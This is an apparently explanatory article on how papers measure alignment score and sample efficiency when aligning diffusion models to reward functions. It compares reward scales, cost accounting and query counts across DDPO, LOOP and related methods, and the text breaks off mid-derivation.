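# Measuring alignment score and sample efficiency in black-box alignment of diffusion models

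## What alignment methods optimise and what they spend

Diffusion models generate images, video, audio and molecules by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Training teaches them to imitate a large body of existing data, but users tend to want something narrower, such as a picture with exactly three cats or a molecule that binds to a particular protein. In this field, alignment means adjusting the model, or the way one draws outputs from it, so that the outputs meet such a wish. Most methods try to raise the number that a reward function gives each output. The reward function can be a program, a model or a person. The field is still small. In *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a 2024 survey since updated, Liu, Shao and colleagues counted papers as of January 2026 and found that 6.5% of alignment studies dealt with diffusion models and the rest with large language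 models.

Papers report an alignment score, usually the mean reward over a set of prompts, and some measure of the resources the method used to reach it. Sample efficiency means reaching a high score with few samples, but papers differ on whether a sample is a call to the reward function, a prompt or an optimisation step.

### From noise to image

In a diffusion model, the forward process gradually adds noise to a real image until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to reverse this process. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes generating a new image by drawing an array of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution and following the reverse process to a clean sample.

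The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes one step of a standard sampler, the DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model). The network estimates the noise in the current array. The sampler subtracts a scaled portion of that estimate, rescales the result and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise. The output becomes the input of the next step. The standard number of steps is 1,000, and each takes one pass through the network.

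Later samplers need far fewer steps. In *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models*, Schweiger, Cremers and Ram (2026) ran Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open text-to-image model used in many alignment papers, with 50 steps, and SDXL-Lightning, a larger model distilled for speed, with 8. One forward pass through the denoising network counts as one function evaluation (NFE), so a 50-step image requires at least 50. A common technique called classifier-free guidance can double that number because it combines two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without. Schweiger and colleagues use guidance but count one evaluation per step, giving 20,000 for 400 images of 50 steps. A reported NFE can therefore be half the number of predictions the network made.

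The prompt is text that describes the wanted image. A text encoder converts it into numbers that the network takes in along with the noisy array. Many images fit any one prompt, and the noise determines which one appears. If the sampler adds no fresh noise during generation, the same prompt and starting noise always produce the same image. For a fixed prompt, the generator is then a function F that turns starting noise z into an image F(z). In Stable Diffusion 1.5, z has 16,384 numbers, because the model works in a compressed space and then decodes the result into an image of 512 × 512 pixels.

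### Reward functions and their scales

The simplest reward in common use is file size. Black and colleagues fixed the resolution, compressed each image as a JPEG and rewarded either small files or large ones. Controlling file size doesn't require a diffusion model, but the reward is exact and takes little compute to calculate. Users also cannot ask for it in a prompt, since captions rarely mention file size.

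Most other rewards build on CLIP or a similar model. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space, where the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well a text and an image match. The CLIP score is that cosine, sometimes rescaled. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the usual formula as 2.5 times the cosine, with negative values set to zero, so the result lies between 0 and 2.5.

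The LAION aesthetic score comes from a small model built on CLIP's image vectors and, according to Black and colleagues, fitted to 176,000 human ratings between 1 and 10. The model doesn't take the prompt as input, as *ReNO* (2024) points out, so an attractive image can score well even if it doesn't match the prompt. It is also unclear whether the score measures beauty. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audited the model on data including 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) reports the audit's conclusion that the score is closer to a measure of photorealism.

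Three further rewards predict which of two images a person would prefer:

- ImageReward: Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, trained it on about 137,000 comparisons by hired annotators.
- HPSv2: Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, fine-tuned CLIP on 798,090 choices.
- PickScore: Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, fine-tuned CLIP on the choices of people who were using a web app to make pictures for themselves.

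All three are estimates, and their accuracy varies with the test images and prompts. In figures collected by Liu and colleagues, HPSv2 picks the image that people preferred in 83.3% of pairs from its own dataset and 65.7% of pairs from ImageReward's. These errors can allow reward overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising but the quality it estimates does not.

*GenEval* (Ghosh, 2023) uses object detectors to check whether the objects named in a prompt appear in the right number, colour and position. The benchmark has 553 prompts in six categories, and the score is the share of correct results. *RAISE* (2026), which refines images over several rounds, reaches 0.94.

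The scales of these rewards are not comparable. Schweiger and colleagues note that ImageReward values usually fall between −2 and 2, while good images score between 0.25 and 0.35 on HPSv2. PickScore multiplies its similarity by a learned constant, so it is on another scale. Scores with the same name can also be on different scales. Xu and colleagues report a CLIP score of 0.2763 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, whereas Jajal, Eliopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms*, report 37.1 for the best images from version 1.5, apparently because they multiply the cosine by 100. The choice of CLIP model also matters, and *CLIPScore* (2021) cautioned that larger versions might produce a different spread of cosines.

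Similar scores on different metrics can also mislead. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, Openjourney scores 0.2614 on ImageReward and 0.2726 on CLIP. Its ImageReward score is the highest of six models, the lowest of which scores −1.2376. Its CLIP score is the second highest, but all six models score between 0.2044 and 0.2763. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has the highest CLIP score, came fourth with human judges.

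Percentages do not solve the problem. Jajal and colleagues compared CoSyNE, a genetic algorithm that searches for better starting noise, with best-of-N, which generates N images independently and keeps the one with the highest reward. The last two columns below are recalculated from their results, and the standard deviation is that of the best-of-N scores.

| Reward | Best-of-N (N = 240) | CoSyNE | Change | Change in standard deviations |
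|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 1.41 | 1.61 | +14% | 0.38 |
| CLIP score | 37.1 | 38.8 | +5% | 0.46 |
| HPSv2 | 0.301 | 0.310 | +3% | 0.45 |
| JPEG size (kB, lower is better) | 66.9 | 39.5 | −41% | 1.54 |

The gain on ImageReward is almost five times as large as the gain on HPSv2 in percent, but slightly smaller in standard deviations. The percentage depends on where zero lies on the scale, which is arbitrary for ImageReward because its training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two images. Adding 1 to every score would leave the loss unchanged but reduce the 14% gain to 8%. The same caution applies to the headline claim of Jajal and colleagues, an ImageReward score 3 to 35% higher than that of rival methods.

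### Two senses of "black-box"

In the looser sense, only the reward function is a black box. The method uses the number it returns and doesn't need its gradient, which describes how small changes to the image would change that number. Black and colleagues used the term this way for DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that trains the generator's weights and so needs full access to the generator.

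In the strict sense, black-box alignment treats the generator as closed too. Jajal and colleagues require that a black-box method use neither gradients nor the model's internal states, which rules out any method that intervenes during denoising. Schweiger and colleagues list "gradient-free" and "black-box" separately in their overview of methods. Diffusion Tree Sampling, which builds a search tree from partly denoised images, is gradient-free but not black-box. Even the strict sense assumes that the user can set the starting noise, which a commercial service that accepts only a prompt would not allow.

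JPEG size has no convenient gradient, so a gradient-free method is the natural choice. ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore are differentiable, and Liu and colleagues observe that a method that uses only these models' scores can discard useful information. Such a method is more general, though, because the same procedure works for a neural network, a chemistry simulation or a human rater.

### Two families, two objectives

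Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights once, so that all later outputs tend to score higher. Write θ for the weights, c for a prompt and x for an image that the model makes from it. The objective is then:

maximise over θ: the expected value of r(x, c), with c drawn from a set of prompts and x from the model with weights θ

Some methods subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

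Inference-time search leaves the weights alone and spends extra computation on each output. In its plainest form it looks for one good starting point:

find the noise z that maximises R(F(z))

Here R is the reward for the given prompt. Other searches adjust the prompt or the noise that the sampler adds at later steps. One can also combine the two families by searching for good noise in a fine-tuned model.

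The first objective is an average over everything the model produces, and the second is a maximum for a single prompt, so papers from the two families tend to report different statistics under the same name, "reward".

### The cost of a score

One identity covers the spending of both families:

**total cost = images generated × steps per image × cost per network pass + reward queries × cost per query + training updates**

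The last term covers all the computation used to change the weights. Inference-time search doesn't have this term, but it repeats the work in the first two for every prompt. Fine-tuning involves all three during training, because it has to generate and score images to learn from them. Afterwards, each new image requires only its own network passes. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also distinguishes one-time computation from computation repeated for each sample, and its method involves both.

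Suppose that methods A and B both generate 100 images in 50 steps each, so each method makes 5,000 network passes. A scores only the finished images, which takes 100 reward queries. B scores every image at ten points during generation, the last being the finished image, which takes 1,000 queries. If a pass and a query each take a hundredth of a second, A needs 51 seconds and B needs 60, a difference few people would care about. If the reward is a slow simulation that takes 10 seconds per query, A needs about 17 minutes and B needs nearly three hours.

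Some alignment methods score images before they are finished. At any step, they can extrapolate from the noisy array to a rough guess at the final picture and score that guess. These scores are uninformative early on. Xu and colleagues found that, in a 40-step process, ImageReward scores generally distinguished good images from bad only from about step 30. Scoring unfinished images can also require more reward calls. When Schweiger and colleagues compared methods using roughly equal numbers of network passes, two that score unfinished images made 2,400 reward calls, while random search made 400.

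Whether the second term matters depends on how much computation each reward call takes. ImageReward has about 446 million parameters and Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 860 million, so scoring an image should take far less computation than the 50 passes that generate it. In the protein experiments of Schweiger and colleagues, the generator has about 60 million parameters, while the reward calls a folding model with about 3 billion. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to computing time, but a fifty-fold difference is large enough that the reward's computation probably matters. When the scorer is a large vision-language model, its calls should be counted separately, as *RAISE* does in reporting 7.3 calls, against 64 for a competing approach.

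The training term can be large. According to *DeRaDiff* (2026), aligning SDXL, a successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, takes 336 GPU hours for one setting of the penalty strength, and a sweep over several settings multiplies that figure. The trust-region search of Schweiger and colleagues takes 226.5 seconds per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 2.5 seconds for a single image without search. At that rate, about 5,300 prompts could be searched in 336 hours. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because the two figures come from different generators and the two methods would not reach the same score. Still, it suggests that search uses less compute for a few hundred images, while fine-tuning uses less for a service that generates millions.

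The identity adds up work but leaves out running time and memory. In the same experiments, Diffusion Tree Sampling made 503 reward calls per prompt and took 925 seconds, about four times as long as trust-region search, which made 400 calls. Schweiger and colleagues attribute this to the tree search being sequential, which makes it hard to process images in batches.

### Mean of all outputs, mean of the best

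When a search generates 240 images for each prompt, researchers can report the mean reward of all 240 or the reward of the best one, averaged over the prompts in either case. Jajal and colleagues report both. For best-of-N on DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult prompts, the best outputs average 1.41 on ImageReward and all outputs average 0.38. Best-of-N does not change the generator, so selection alone accounts for the difference of 1.03, which is about five times CoSyNE's lead over best-of-N.

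The best-output mean suits a user who wants one picture and is willing to generate 240 to get it. It is hard to interpret without N, because more draws raise the expected maximum. The all-output mean suits a fine-tuned model, whose users expect the first picture to be good. Comparing a fine-tuned model's all-output mean with a search method's best-output mean would favour the search method, unless the fine-tuned model gets the same number of draws.

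Baselines also vary between papers. Schweiger and colleagues report an ImageReward of −0.16 for plain Stable Diffusion 1.5 on DrawBench. The 0.38 that Jajal and colleagues report for best-of-N should measure nearly the same thing, because best-of-N draws its images independently from the unchanged model. Different sampler or guidance settings probably explain the gap. At 0.54, it is larger than most of the differences between competing search methods, so it is unsafe to compare scores taken from different papers' tables.

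### Fixed budget and fixed target

A fixed-budget comparison gives every method the same budget and compares the scores they reach. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) does this with 200 reward evaluations per method.

A fixed-target comparison measures the resources each method uses to reach a set score. Jajal and colleagues make such a comparison in passing when they report that PGPE, another of their evolutionary algorithms, needs more than 10 steps to overtake best-of-N.

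The unit in which a budget is fixed can favour some methods over others. A budget counted in network passes favours methods that make many reward queries, while one counted in queries favours methods that need many passes for each query. The ranking of methods can also change with the size of the budget. Jajal and colleagues tested zero-order search, which makes small changes to the best noise found so far, and SVDD, which selects among partly denoised images, on a second set of prompts. Zero-order search scored higher on ImageReward in short runs (1.53 to 1.06), but SVDD scored higher in long runs of roughly 20 minutes per prompt (1.72 to 1.66). Work on molecular optimisation avoids choosing a single budget size by measuring the area under the curve of score against budget used.

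## Counting reward queries: DDPO

Many fine-tuning papers measure efficiency by counting reward queries. This convention goes back to DDPO, a reinforcement learning method that Black and colleagues introduced in 2023. They plot reward against the number of calls to the reward function because, they argue, evaluating the reward becomes the limiting factor in many practical applications. That holds for slow reward functions but hardly for one that measures JPEG file size, and methods also differ in how much other computation they do per query.

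### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

To make good images more likely, a reinforcement learning method needs the probability that the model produces them. For a diffusion model this probability is intractable, because many paths through the noise can end in the same image. Black and colleagues avoid the problem by treating every denoising step as a separate decision. The state is the prompt c, the step number t and the current noisy array xₜ. The action is the next, slightly cleaner array xₜ₋₁. The reward is zero until the last step, when the reward function scores the finished image x₀. Standard samplers draw xₜ₋₁ from a Gaussian with a fixed variance and a mean that the network predicts, so the probability of a single step has an exact formula.

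The simpler version of the method, DDPO-SF, uses the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. ("Score" here refers to the gradient of a log-probability and has nothing to do with the alignment score.) It estimates how to change the weights θ as follows:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · r(x₀, c) ]

J is the expected reward, and E is an average over images generated with the current weights. Each gradient in the sum points towards weights that would make that step more likely, and the reward scales the gradient. The formula uses only the reward's value, so the reward function can be a black box. In practice, Black and colleagues subtract the running mean reward for the prompt and divide by the standard deviation. If an image's reward is below average, the update then makes the steps that produced it less likely.

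This average is valid only for images that the current weights produced, so DDPO-SF has to discard each batch after one update. DDPO-IS uses importance sampling to get several updates out of the same batch:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ (p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)) · ∇ log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · r(x₀, c) ]

Here p_old is the probability under the weights that generated the batch. A step that has become twice as likely since then counts double, to make up for appearing too rarely in the old batch. The correction becomes inaccurate when the new weights move too far from the old ones, so Black and colleagues clip the ratio once it differs from 1 by more than 0.0001, a much tighter limit than is usual in reinforcement learning. Both versions collect 256 images per round, from which DDPO-SF makes one update and DDPO-IS makes four.

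### DDPO against reward-weighted regression

The main baseline in the paper is reward-weighted regression (RWR). It generates images, weights each one exponentially by its reward, and continues ordinary denoising training on the weighted images. A sparse variant discards the lowest-scoring 90% and weights the rest equally. RWR maximises the reward only roughly, because the ordinary training loss only bounds the probability of an image.

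Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three tasks: making JPEG files small (compressibility), making them large (incompressibility) and raising the LAION aesthetic score. The prompts were names of animals, 398 for the file-size tasks and 45 for the aesthetic one. DDPO clearly beat both forms of RWR on all three tasks for the same number of reward queries. DDPO-IS did slightly better than DDPO-SF, probably because it makes more updates.

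Besides using a different formula, DDPO generates fresh images after every 256 queries, whereas RWR makes 10,000 queries before it trains. When Black and colleagues gave RWR smaller batches, its results improved up to a point and then got worse. It never reached DDPO's final reward at any batch size they tried, so fresher images can explain only part of DDPO's lead.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) note in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* that DDPO's original aesthetic curve came from an implementation with a bug. The DDPO team gave them new results, in which the method reaches a score of 7.4 after 50,000 queries.

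### A single point against DPOK

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) had independently developed a similar method in *DPOK*. It also treats denoising as a sequence of decisions, but it adds a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Ideally the penalty would be the KL divergence between the two models' image distributions, which measures how much they differ. That divergence is intractable, so the method penalises the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps, which is an upper bound on it.

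To compare DDPO directly with DPOK, Black and colleagues switched to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), as DPOK does. Both methods optimised ImageReward on four prompts, including "a green colored rabbit" and "four wolves in the park". DDPO-IS scored higher on all four, without any penalty for drift. However, Black and colleagues copied DPOK's scores from the DPOK paper rather than rerunning the method, and that paper reports them at only one point in training, after 20,000 reward queries.

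A single point shows how the methods rank at one query budget. It can't show how many queries DPOK would need to match DDPO, whether DPOK's reward was still rising, or whether the two curves cross. This matters especially for DPOK because its penalty keeps it close to the original model, which lowers its reward somewhat. At 20,000 queries, a method that gains reward slowly but damages the model less can look the same as one that is simply worse.

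The query budgets may also have differed. DDPO trained one model on all four prompts, while DPOK trained a separate model for each. If every DPOK model used 20,000 queries, the four used 80,000 in total, and DDPO's advantage is larger than it appears. A shared model can also transfer what it learns between prompts. In another experiment, the original model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", and Black and colleagues attribute its later improvement entirely to training on other prompts.

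DDPO's curves extend further and show why the stopping point matters. On "four wolves in the park", the LAION aesthetic score, used as a held-out reward, began to drop within 25,000 queries. Black and colleagues interpret this as overoptimisation, though neither severe nor unreasonably fast. Other rewards led to more obvious failures. Training for large files eventually produced pure noise. When a vision-language model rewarded the correct number of animals, the generator learned to write the number into the picture, in one case "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Black and colleagues chose their sample images by hand-picking the last checkpoint before deterioration. Queries after that point raise the training reward without making the model more useful.

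### Work per query

On the query axis, an image counts once whether a method uses it for one small update or trains on it many times. The table below compares the settings in the DDPO paper. The last three rows are calculated from these settings and exclude the extra predictions for guidance.

| | DDPO-SF | DDPO-IS | RWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per round | 256 | 256 | 10,000 |
| Updates per round | 1 | 4 | 400 |
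| Updates per 1,000 queries | 4 | 16 | 40 |
| Network passes to generate an image | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Training passes per query | 50 | 50 | about 5 |

RWR makes the most updates per query, but DDPO does about ten times as many training passes as RWR because it trains on all 50 steps of every image. This estimate assumes that RWR trains on one random step of each image in a batch, as ordinary denoising training does. A training pass also includes a backward pass, which by a common rule of thumb takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. On that basis, DDPO uses about three times as much network computation per query as RWR. Plotting reward against computation would shrink DDPO's lead but probably not reverse the final ranking, since RWR levelled off below DDPO at every batch size.

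Running times don't settle the matter. Both methods took about four hours to reach 50,000 images, but on different generations of Google's TPU chips.

### What a gradient adds

A query to a differentiable reward function can also return a gradient, with one component for each of the 786,432 colour values of a 512 × 512 image. DRaFT, the method of Clark and colleagues, backpropagates this gradient through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Fan and colleagues had decided against this approach because it needs a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable. Clark and colleagues did find that gradients exploded over long chains of steps, but backpropagating through only the last step largely solved the problem. After training on HPSv2, the version that backpropagates through all 50 steps scored 0.303 and the last-step version scored 0.347, compared with 0.270 for the original model.

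On the aesthetic task, Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT learns more than 200 times faster than DDPO. If this factor refers to reward queries, DRaFT would reach a score of 7.4 with fewer than 250 queries instead of 50,000. DRaFT isn't a black-box method, so the ratio shows how much a gradient helps but is little help in choosing among black-box methods. DRaFT can't use the file size that an ordinary JPEG program returns, so for their compressibility task, Clark and colleagues had to write a differentiable version of JPEG and reward images that lost little detail in compression.

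Even among gradient methods, the efficiency ranking can depend on the unit of measurement. A variant called DRaFT-LV adds fresh noise to two copies of each finished image, denoises each copy in a single step and scores both along with the original. It learns about twice as fast as last-step DRaFT for roughly 10% more computation, so it is more efficient per image and per unit of computation. But it needs three reward evaluations per generated image instead of one, so even with half as many images, it makes about 1.5 times as many reward queries to get equally far.

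### The same axis in 2025

Later papers also report reward against the number of reward queries. *DiffExp* (2025) does so for a technique that generates more varied images during fine-tuning and works with both policy-gradient and gradient-based methods. *Towards Better Alignment* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does so to compare DDPO with the method it introduces, B²-DiffuRL.

DDPO gives every denoising step of an image the same reward, even if only a few steps made the image good or bad. To address this, B²-DiffuRL first trains on the later steps and gradually includes the earlier ones. It also continues denoising a partly denoised image along three separate branches and learns from the contrast between the best and worst results. Any differences between these results must come from the steps after the split.

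For an equal number of queries, B²-DiffuRL almost always had a higher CLIP score than DDPO on three types of prompt. Hu and colleagues also measured diversity after 25,600 queries, using the inception score, which is higher for more varied images. On prompts about animals doing human activities, the original model's inception score was 1.318, compared with 1.289 after training with DDPO and 1.313 with B²-DiffuRL. Reporting diversity at the same query count helps to detect a method that raises its reward by making all its images alike.

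The query count understates B²-DiffuRL's savings because it doesn't include training time. Fifty rounds of training took about 36 hours with B²-DiffuRL and 60 with DDPO, mainly because B²-DiffuRL skips the early denoising steps for much of its training. The queries also aren't equivalent to those in the original DDPO experiments. Hu and colleagues generate images in 20 denoising steps instead of 50, so 25,600 images take 512,000 steps rather than 1.28 million.

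Their running times also provide evidence about the claim that the reward is the bottleneck. With the CLIP score as the reward, 25,600 queries took about 36 hours. The same number took about 80 hours when the vision-language model LLaVA described each image and a text model compared the description with the prompt. If everything else ran at the same speed, the slower reward added about six seconds per query and accounted for at least 55% of the total time. The number of reward queries is then a reasonable proxy for running time with the LLaVA reward, but not with the CLIP score.

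It is also unclear whether the 25,600 queries include every image scored. B²-DiffuRL scores all three images in a branching group but trains on at most two. With 256 groups per round, 50 rounds would take 38,400 reward calls, at most 25,600 of them for images used in training. The match with the reported figure may be a coincidence, but papers should state whether their query counts include discarded images.

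### Several reward models, one image

Reward queries are harder to count when several reward models score the same image. *Sample Reward Soups* (2026), by Yao, Pan and colleagues, gives users a choice of trade-offs, for example between an attractive image and a small file. The user sets L different weightings of M rewards, and the method produces one image for each weighting. At each of T denoising steps during inference, it draws N random variations of the next array, scores them and moves the array towards those that scored well.

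The standard approach, called weighted sum, treats each weighting separately. M of the weightings involve a single reward and need NT queries each. For the remaining L − M, all M reward models score every variation, which takes NTM queries per weighting. The total is:

NTM + NTM(L − M) = NTM(L − M + 1)

With N = 30, T = 50, two rewards and six weightings, this comes to 15,000 queries per prompt. With three rewards and the 13 weightings that Yao and colleagues use for that case, it would be 49,500. In their abstract, they describe the growth as exponential in the number of rewards. In the formula, such growth can only come from L, because covering the trade-offs among more rewards takes many more weightings.

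Sample Reward Soups saves queries during the first K steps, when the arrays for different weightings are still similar. It scores variations only for the single-reward weightings and blends the results to guide the others. The table shows the time per prompt that Yao and colleagues measured for the aesthetic and compressibility rewards. The number of images scored is recalculated from their settings and includes each image once, even if two reward models score it.

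| Method | Reward queries | Images scored | Minutes | Minutes per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soups, K = 50 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 9.7 | 3.2 |
| Soups, K = 40 | 5,400 | 4,200 | 13.7 | 3.3 |
| Soups, K = 20 | 10,200 | 6,600 | 21.1 | 3.2 |
| Weighted sum | 15,000 | 9,000 | 28.8 | 3.2 |

With K = 20, the method gives results close to those of weighted sum with 32% fewer queries but only 27% less time. The number of images scored also falls by 27%. Time falls with the number of images because the method has to decode each array into a picture before any reward model can score it. In a separate timing run with K = 20, decoding took 19.2 of 20.4 minutes and the reward models took 0.8. Scoring a decoded picture with a second reward model therefore adds very little time, although it counts as a full query.

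This affects the paper's main claim that the method needs 1.8 to 2.7 times fewer queries for equally good trade-offs. In that comparison, Yao and colleagues reduced weighted sum's budget by drawing fewer variations per step. When both methods made 3,000 queries, Soups took 9.2 minutes, longer than weighted sum's 8.2, because it had more images to decode.

For DDPO, Black and colleagues count LLaVA's description and the text comparison that follows as one query, though two models are involved. Clark and colleagues trained one generator on a weighted combination of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. Each image would count as one query by the DDPO convention and three by that of Yao and colleagues. Reporting both the number of images scored and the number of calls to each reward model would remove the ambiguity.

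## Counting training prompts: LOOP

Some papers measure sample efficiency by counting training prompts instead of reward queries. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) uses this count to compare DDPO with its own method, LOOP (leave-one-out PPO), which generates several images for every prompt. LOOP scores higher than DDPO for the same number of prompts, but it makes several times as many reward queries.

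### Comparing images of the same prompt

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the general reinforcement learning algorithm that DDPO-IS adapts to diffusion models. LOOP keeps its clipped importance weights but changes what it compares each reward with. For each prompt c, it draws K arrays of starting noise, generates K images and scores them all. It then subtracts from each image's reward a baseline, the mean reward of the other K − 1 images. If an image beats the others, the update makes it more likely. LOOP maximises:

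J(θ) = E[ (1/K) Σᵢ Σₜ clip(p_θ(xⁱₜ₋₁ | xⁱₜ, c) / p_old(xⁱₜ₋₁ | xⁱₜ, c), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · (r(xⁱ₀, c) − bⁱ) ]

bⁱ = (1/(K − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ r(xʲ₀, c)

Here i numbers the images of one prompt, t numbers the denoising steps, and ε is 0.0001, as in DDPO. Suppose four images score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The best image scores 0.2 above the mean of the other three, and the worst scores 0.2 below the mean of its other three. The middle two get about −0.07 and +0.07, so each counts a third as much as the best or worst image.

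Gupta and colleagues leave out the image's own reward because including it would bias the estimate, but this bias only affects the size of the update. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows that subtracting the mean of all K samples and dividing by K − 1 instead of K gives the same result as leaving the reward out. With K = 4, omitting this correction would shrink every update by a quarter, which a higher learning rate could offset.

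DDPO's baseline is a running mean of rewards earned by older versions of the model, so it can lag behind as the model improves. In a small test on the aesthetic task, the leave-one-out baseline gave higher rewards than the running mean, and the gap widened later in training. Gupta and colleagues suggest the lag as the explanation. They don't say how many images per prompt they sampled with each baseline, so the test may not isolate the baseline's effect.

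### Two meanings of "sample"

Gupta and colleagues define sample efficiency as better performance for the same number of training prompts. The leave-one-out idea comes from *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (2019), in which Kool, van Hoof and Welling trained a network to find short routes in the travelling salesman problem. They describe one attempt per problem as data-inefficient and report that several attempts per problem let the network learn from much less data, measured by the number of problems rather than attempts.

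Extra attempts also took fairly little compute in that setting because, as Kool and colleagues point out, the part of the network that encodes the problem has to run only once per problem. An image generator can also reuse the encoded prompt, but it still has to repeat all 50 denoising steps for every image. Even for language models, *Back to Basics* (2024) lists longer sampling time as a drawback of a leave-one-out baseline. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge an "O(K) sampling overhead" for LOOP, meaning that the amount of sampling grows in proportion to K.

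Elsewhere in the paper, "sample" means an image. Gupta and colleagues call PPO more sample-efficient than REINFORCE because it can reuse images. In that sense, LOOP would be more efficient than DDPO only if it reached the same score with fewer images, but their experiments don't test this.

### Scores at equal epochs

The experiments use Stable Diffusion 2 with 50 denoising steps. Gupta and colleagues trained all the weights of the denoising network because LoRA gave unsatisfactory results. Five of their seven tasks come from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that tests whether a generator gets the attributes, positions and number of objects right. For example, if the prompt asks for a black ball and a white cat, a typical failure is a ball of the wrong colour.

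The LOOP paper trained each method three times and averaged the reward of 10 images for every test prompt. Because the score averages all 10 images, LOOP gets no best-of-N advantage from drawing several images during training. The test prompts were new, but the reward was the same one used in training. The last row of the table is calculated on the assumption that all methods process the same number of prompts per epoch.

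| Task | Stable Diffusion 2 | DDPO | LOOP, K = 2 | LOOP, K = 3 | LOOP, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.507 | 0.682 | 0.679 | 0.752 | 0.786 |
| Shape | 0.422 | 0.566 | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.668 |
| Texture | 0.492 | 0.691 | 0.694 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| Spatial relations | 0.134 | 0.196 | 0.180 | 0.197 | 0.214 |
| Number of objects | 0.458 | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.524 | 0.542 |
| Aesthetic score | – | 6.68 | 6.73 | 7.12 | 7.71 |
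| Image–text alignment | – | 20.46 | 20.77 | 20.62 | 20.91 |
| Relative reward queries | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

LOOP with K = 4 has the highest score on every task. On colour, its lead over DDPO is about nine times the standard deviation of LOOP's three runs. Its lead on image–text alignment is much less certain, because it is about the same size as the standard deviation of DDPO's runs. With K = 2, LOOP roughly matches DDPO on most tasks and does worse on spatial relations.

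### From epochs to reward queries

The training curves plot reward against epochs, which are rounds of generating images and training on them. The conversion to reward queries is:

reward queries = epochs × prompts per epoch × images per prompt

The curves cover 200 epochs. If each epoch used 100 prompts, DDPO would make 20,000 queries, and LOOP with K = 4 would make 80,000. Generating the images would take 1 million network passes for DDPO and 4 million for LOOP. Training also takes more compute as K grows because LOOP trains on every image.

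By this count, K = 2 is a poor choice because it doubles the number of queries for about the same score. K = 4 is harder to judge. It raises the original model's colour score by 0.279, compared with 0.176 for DDPO, so it makes 1.6 times the gain with four times the queries. This doesn't show that DDPO is more efficient, because gains usually get smaller as training continues. DDPO might need far more than four times as many queries to match the K = 4 score of 0.786, or might never reach it.

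Running times point in the same direction as the conversion. Gupta and colleagues chart the mean hours for each task on an axis that extends to 30 hours. DDPO is the fastest on every task, and LOOP takes longer as K rises. Peak memory increases only modestly, so the higher score at K = 4 mainly requires more time.

### A control with equal queries

Testing whether grouping the images helps would require giving DDPO as many images as LOOP, either by training it for K times as many epochs or by using K times as many prompts in each epoch. Gupta and colleagues report neither experiment. In their training curves, LOOP with K = 4 has used as many queries by epoch 50 as DDPO has by epoch 200, but they don't give test scores for that comparison.

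DDPO may well have had room to improve. Its aesthetic score of 6.68 is well below the 7.4 in the DRaFT paper, but the 7.4 comes from a different version of Stable Diffusion and different prompts, so the gap is only weak evidence.

Later work on images shows that such controls are practical. In *CAST* (2026), every reinforcement learning method in the main comparison gets 128 prompts, 2,048 images and 128 updates. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) first replaces the gradient estimator while keeping the number of prompts per epoch constant. It adds more prompts in a later step, since the new method needs only two images per prompt.

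Larger groups may also hurt training when they displace prompts. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026) reports that 16 images per prompt worked better than 8, but 32 made training unstable. It attributes the instability to fitting fewer distinct prompts into each batch. LOOP's largest group has only four images, so this result doesn't predict the best group size for LOOP.

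The learning rate complicates the control because all methods in the LOOP paper use the same one, although they average over different numbers of images. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) studied this problem for language models by comparing two ways of selecting training prompts across ten combinations of prompts per step and answers per prompt. The two methods worked best with opposite combinations and different learning rates, and changing either the combination or the learning rate could change which method looked better. A fair test of DDPO would therefore tune its learning rate for the larger budget.

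### Does grouping reduce the variance more?

Each update rests on a random handful of images, so its direction varies by chance. Gupta and colleagues argue that LOOP reduces this variance, and they offer a proof that averaging K independent images divides it by K². The same proof appears in Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, a doctoral thesis. The correct divisor is K. If X is the contribution of one image, then:

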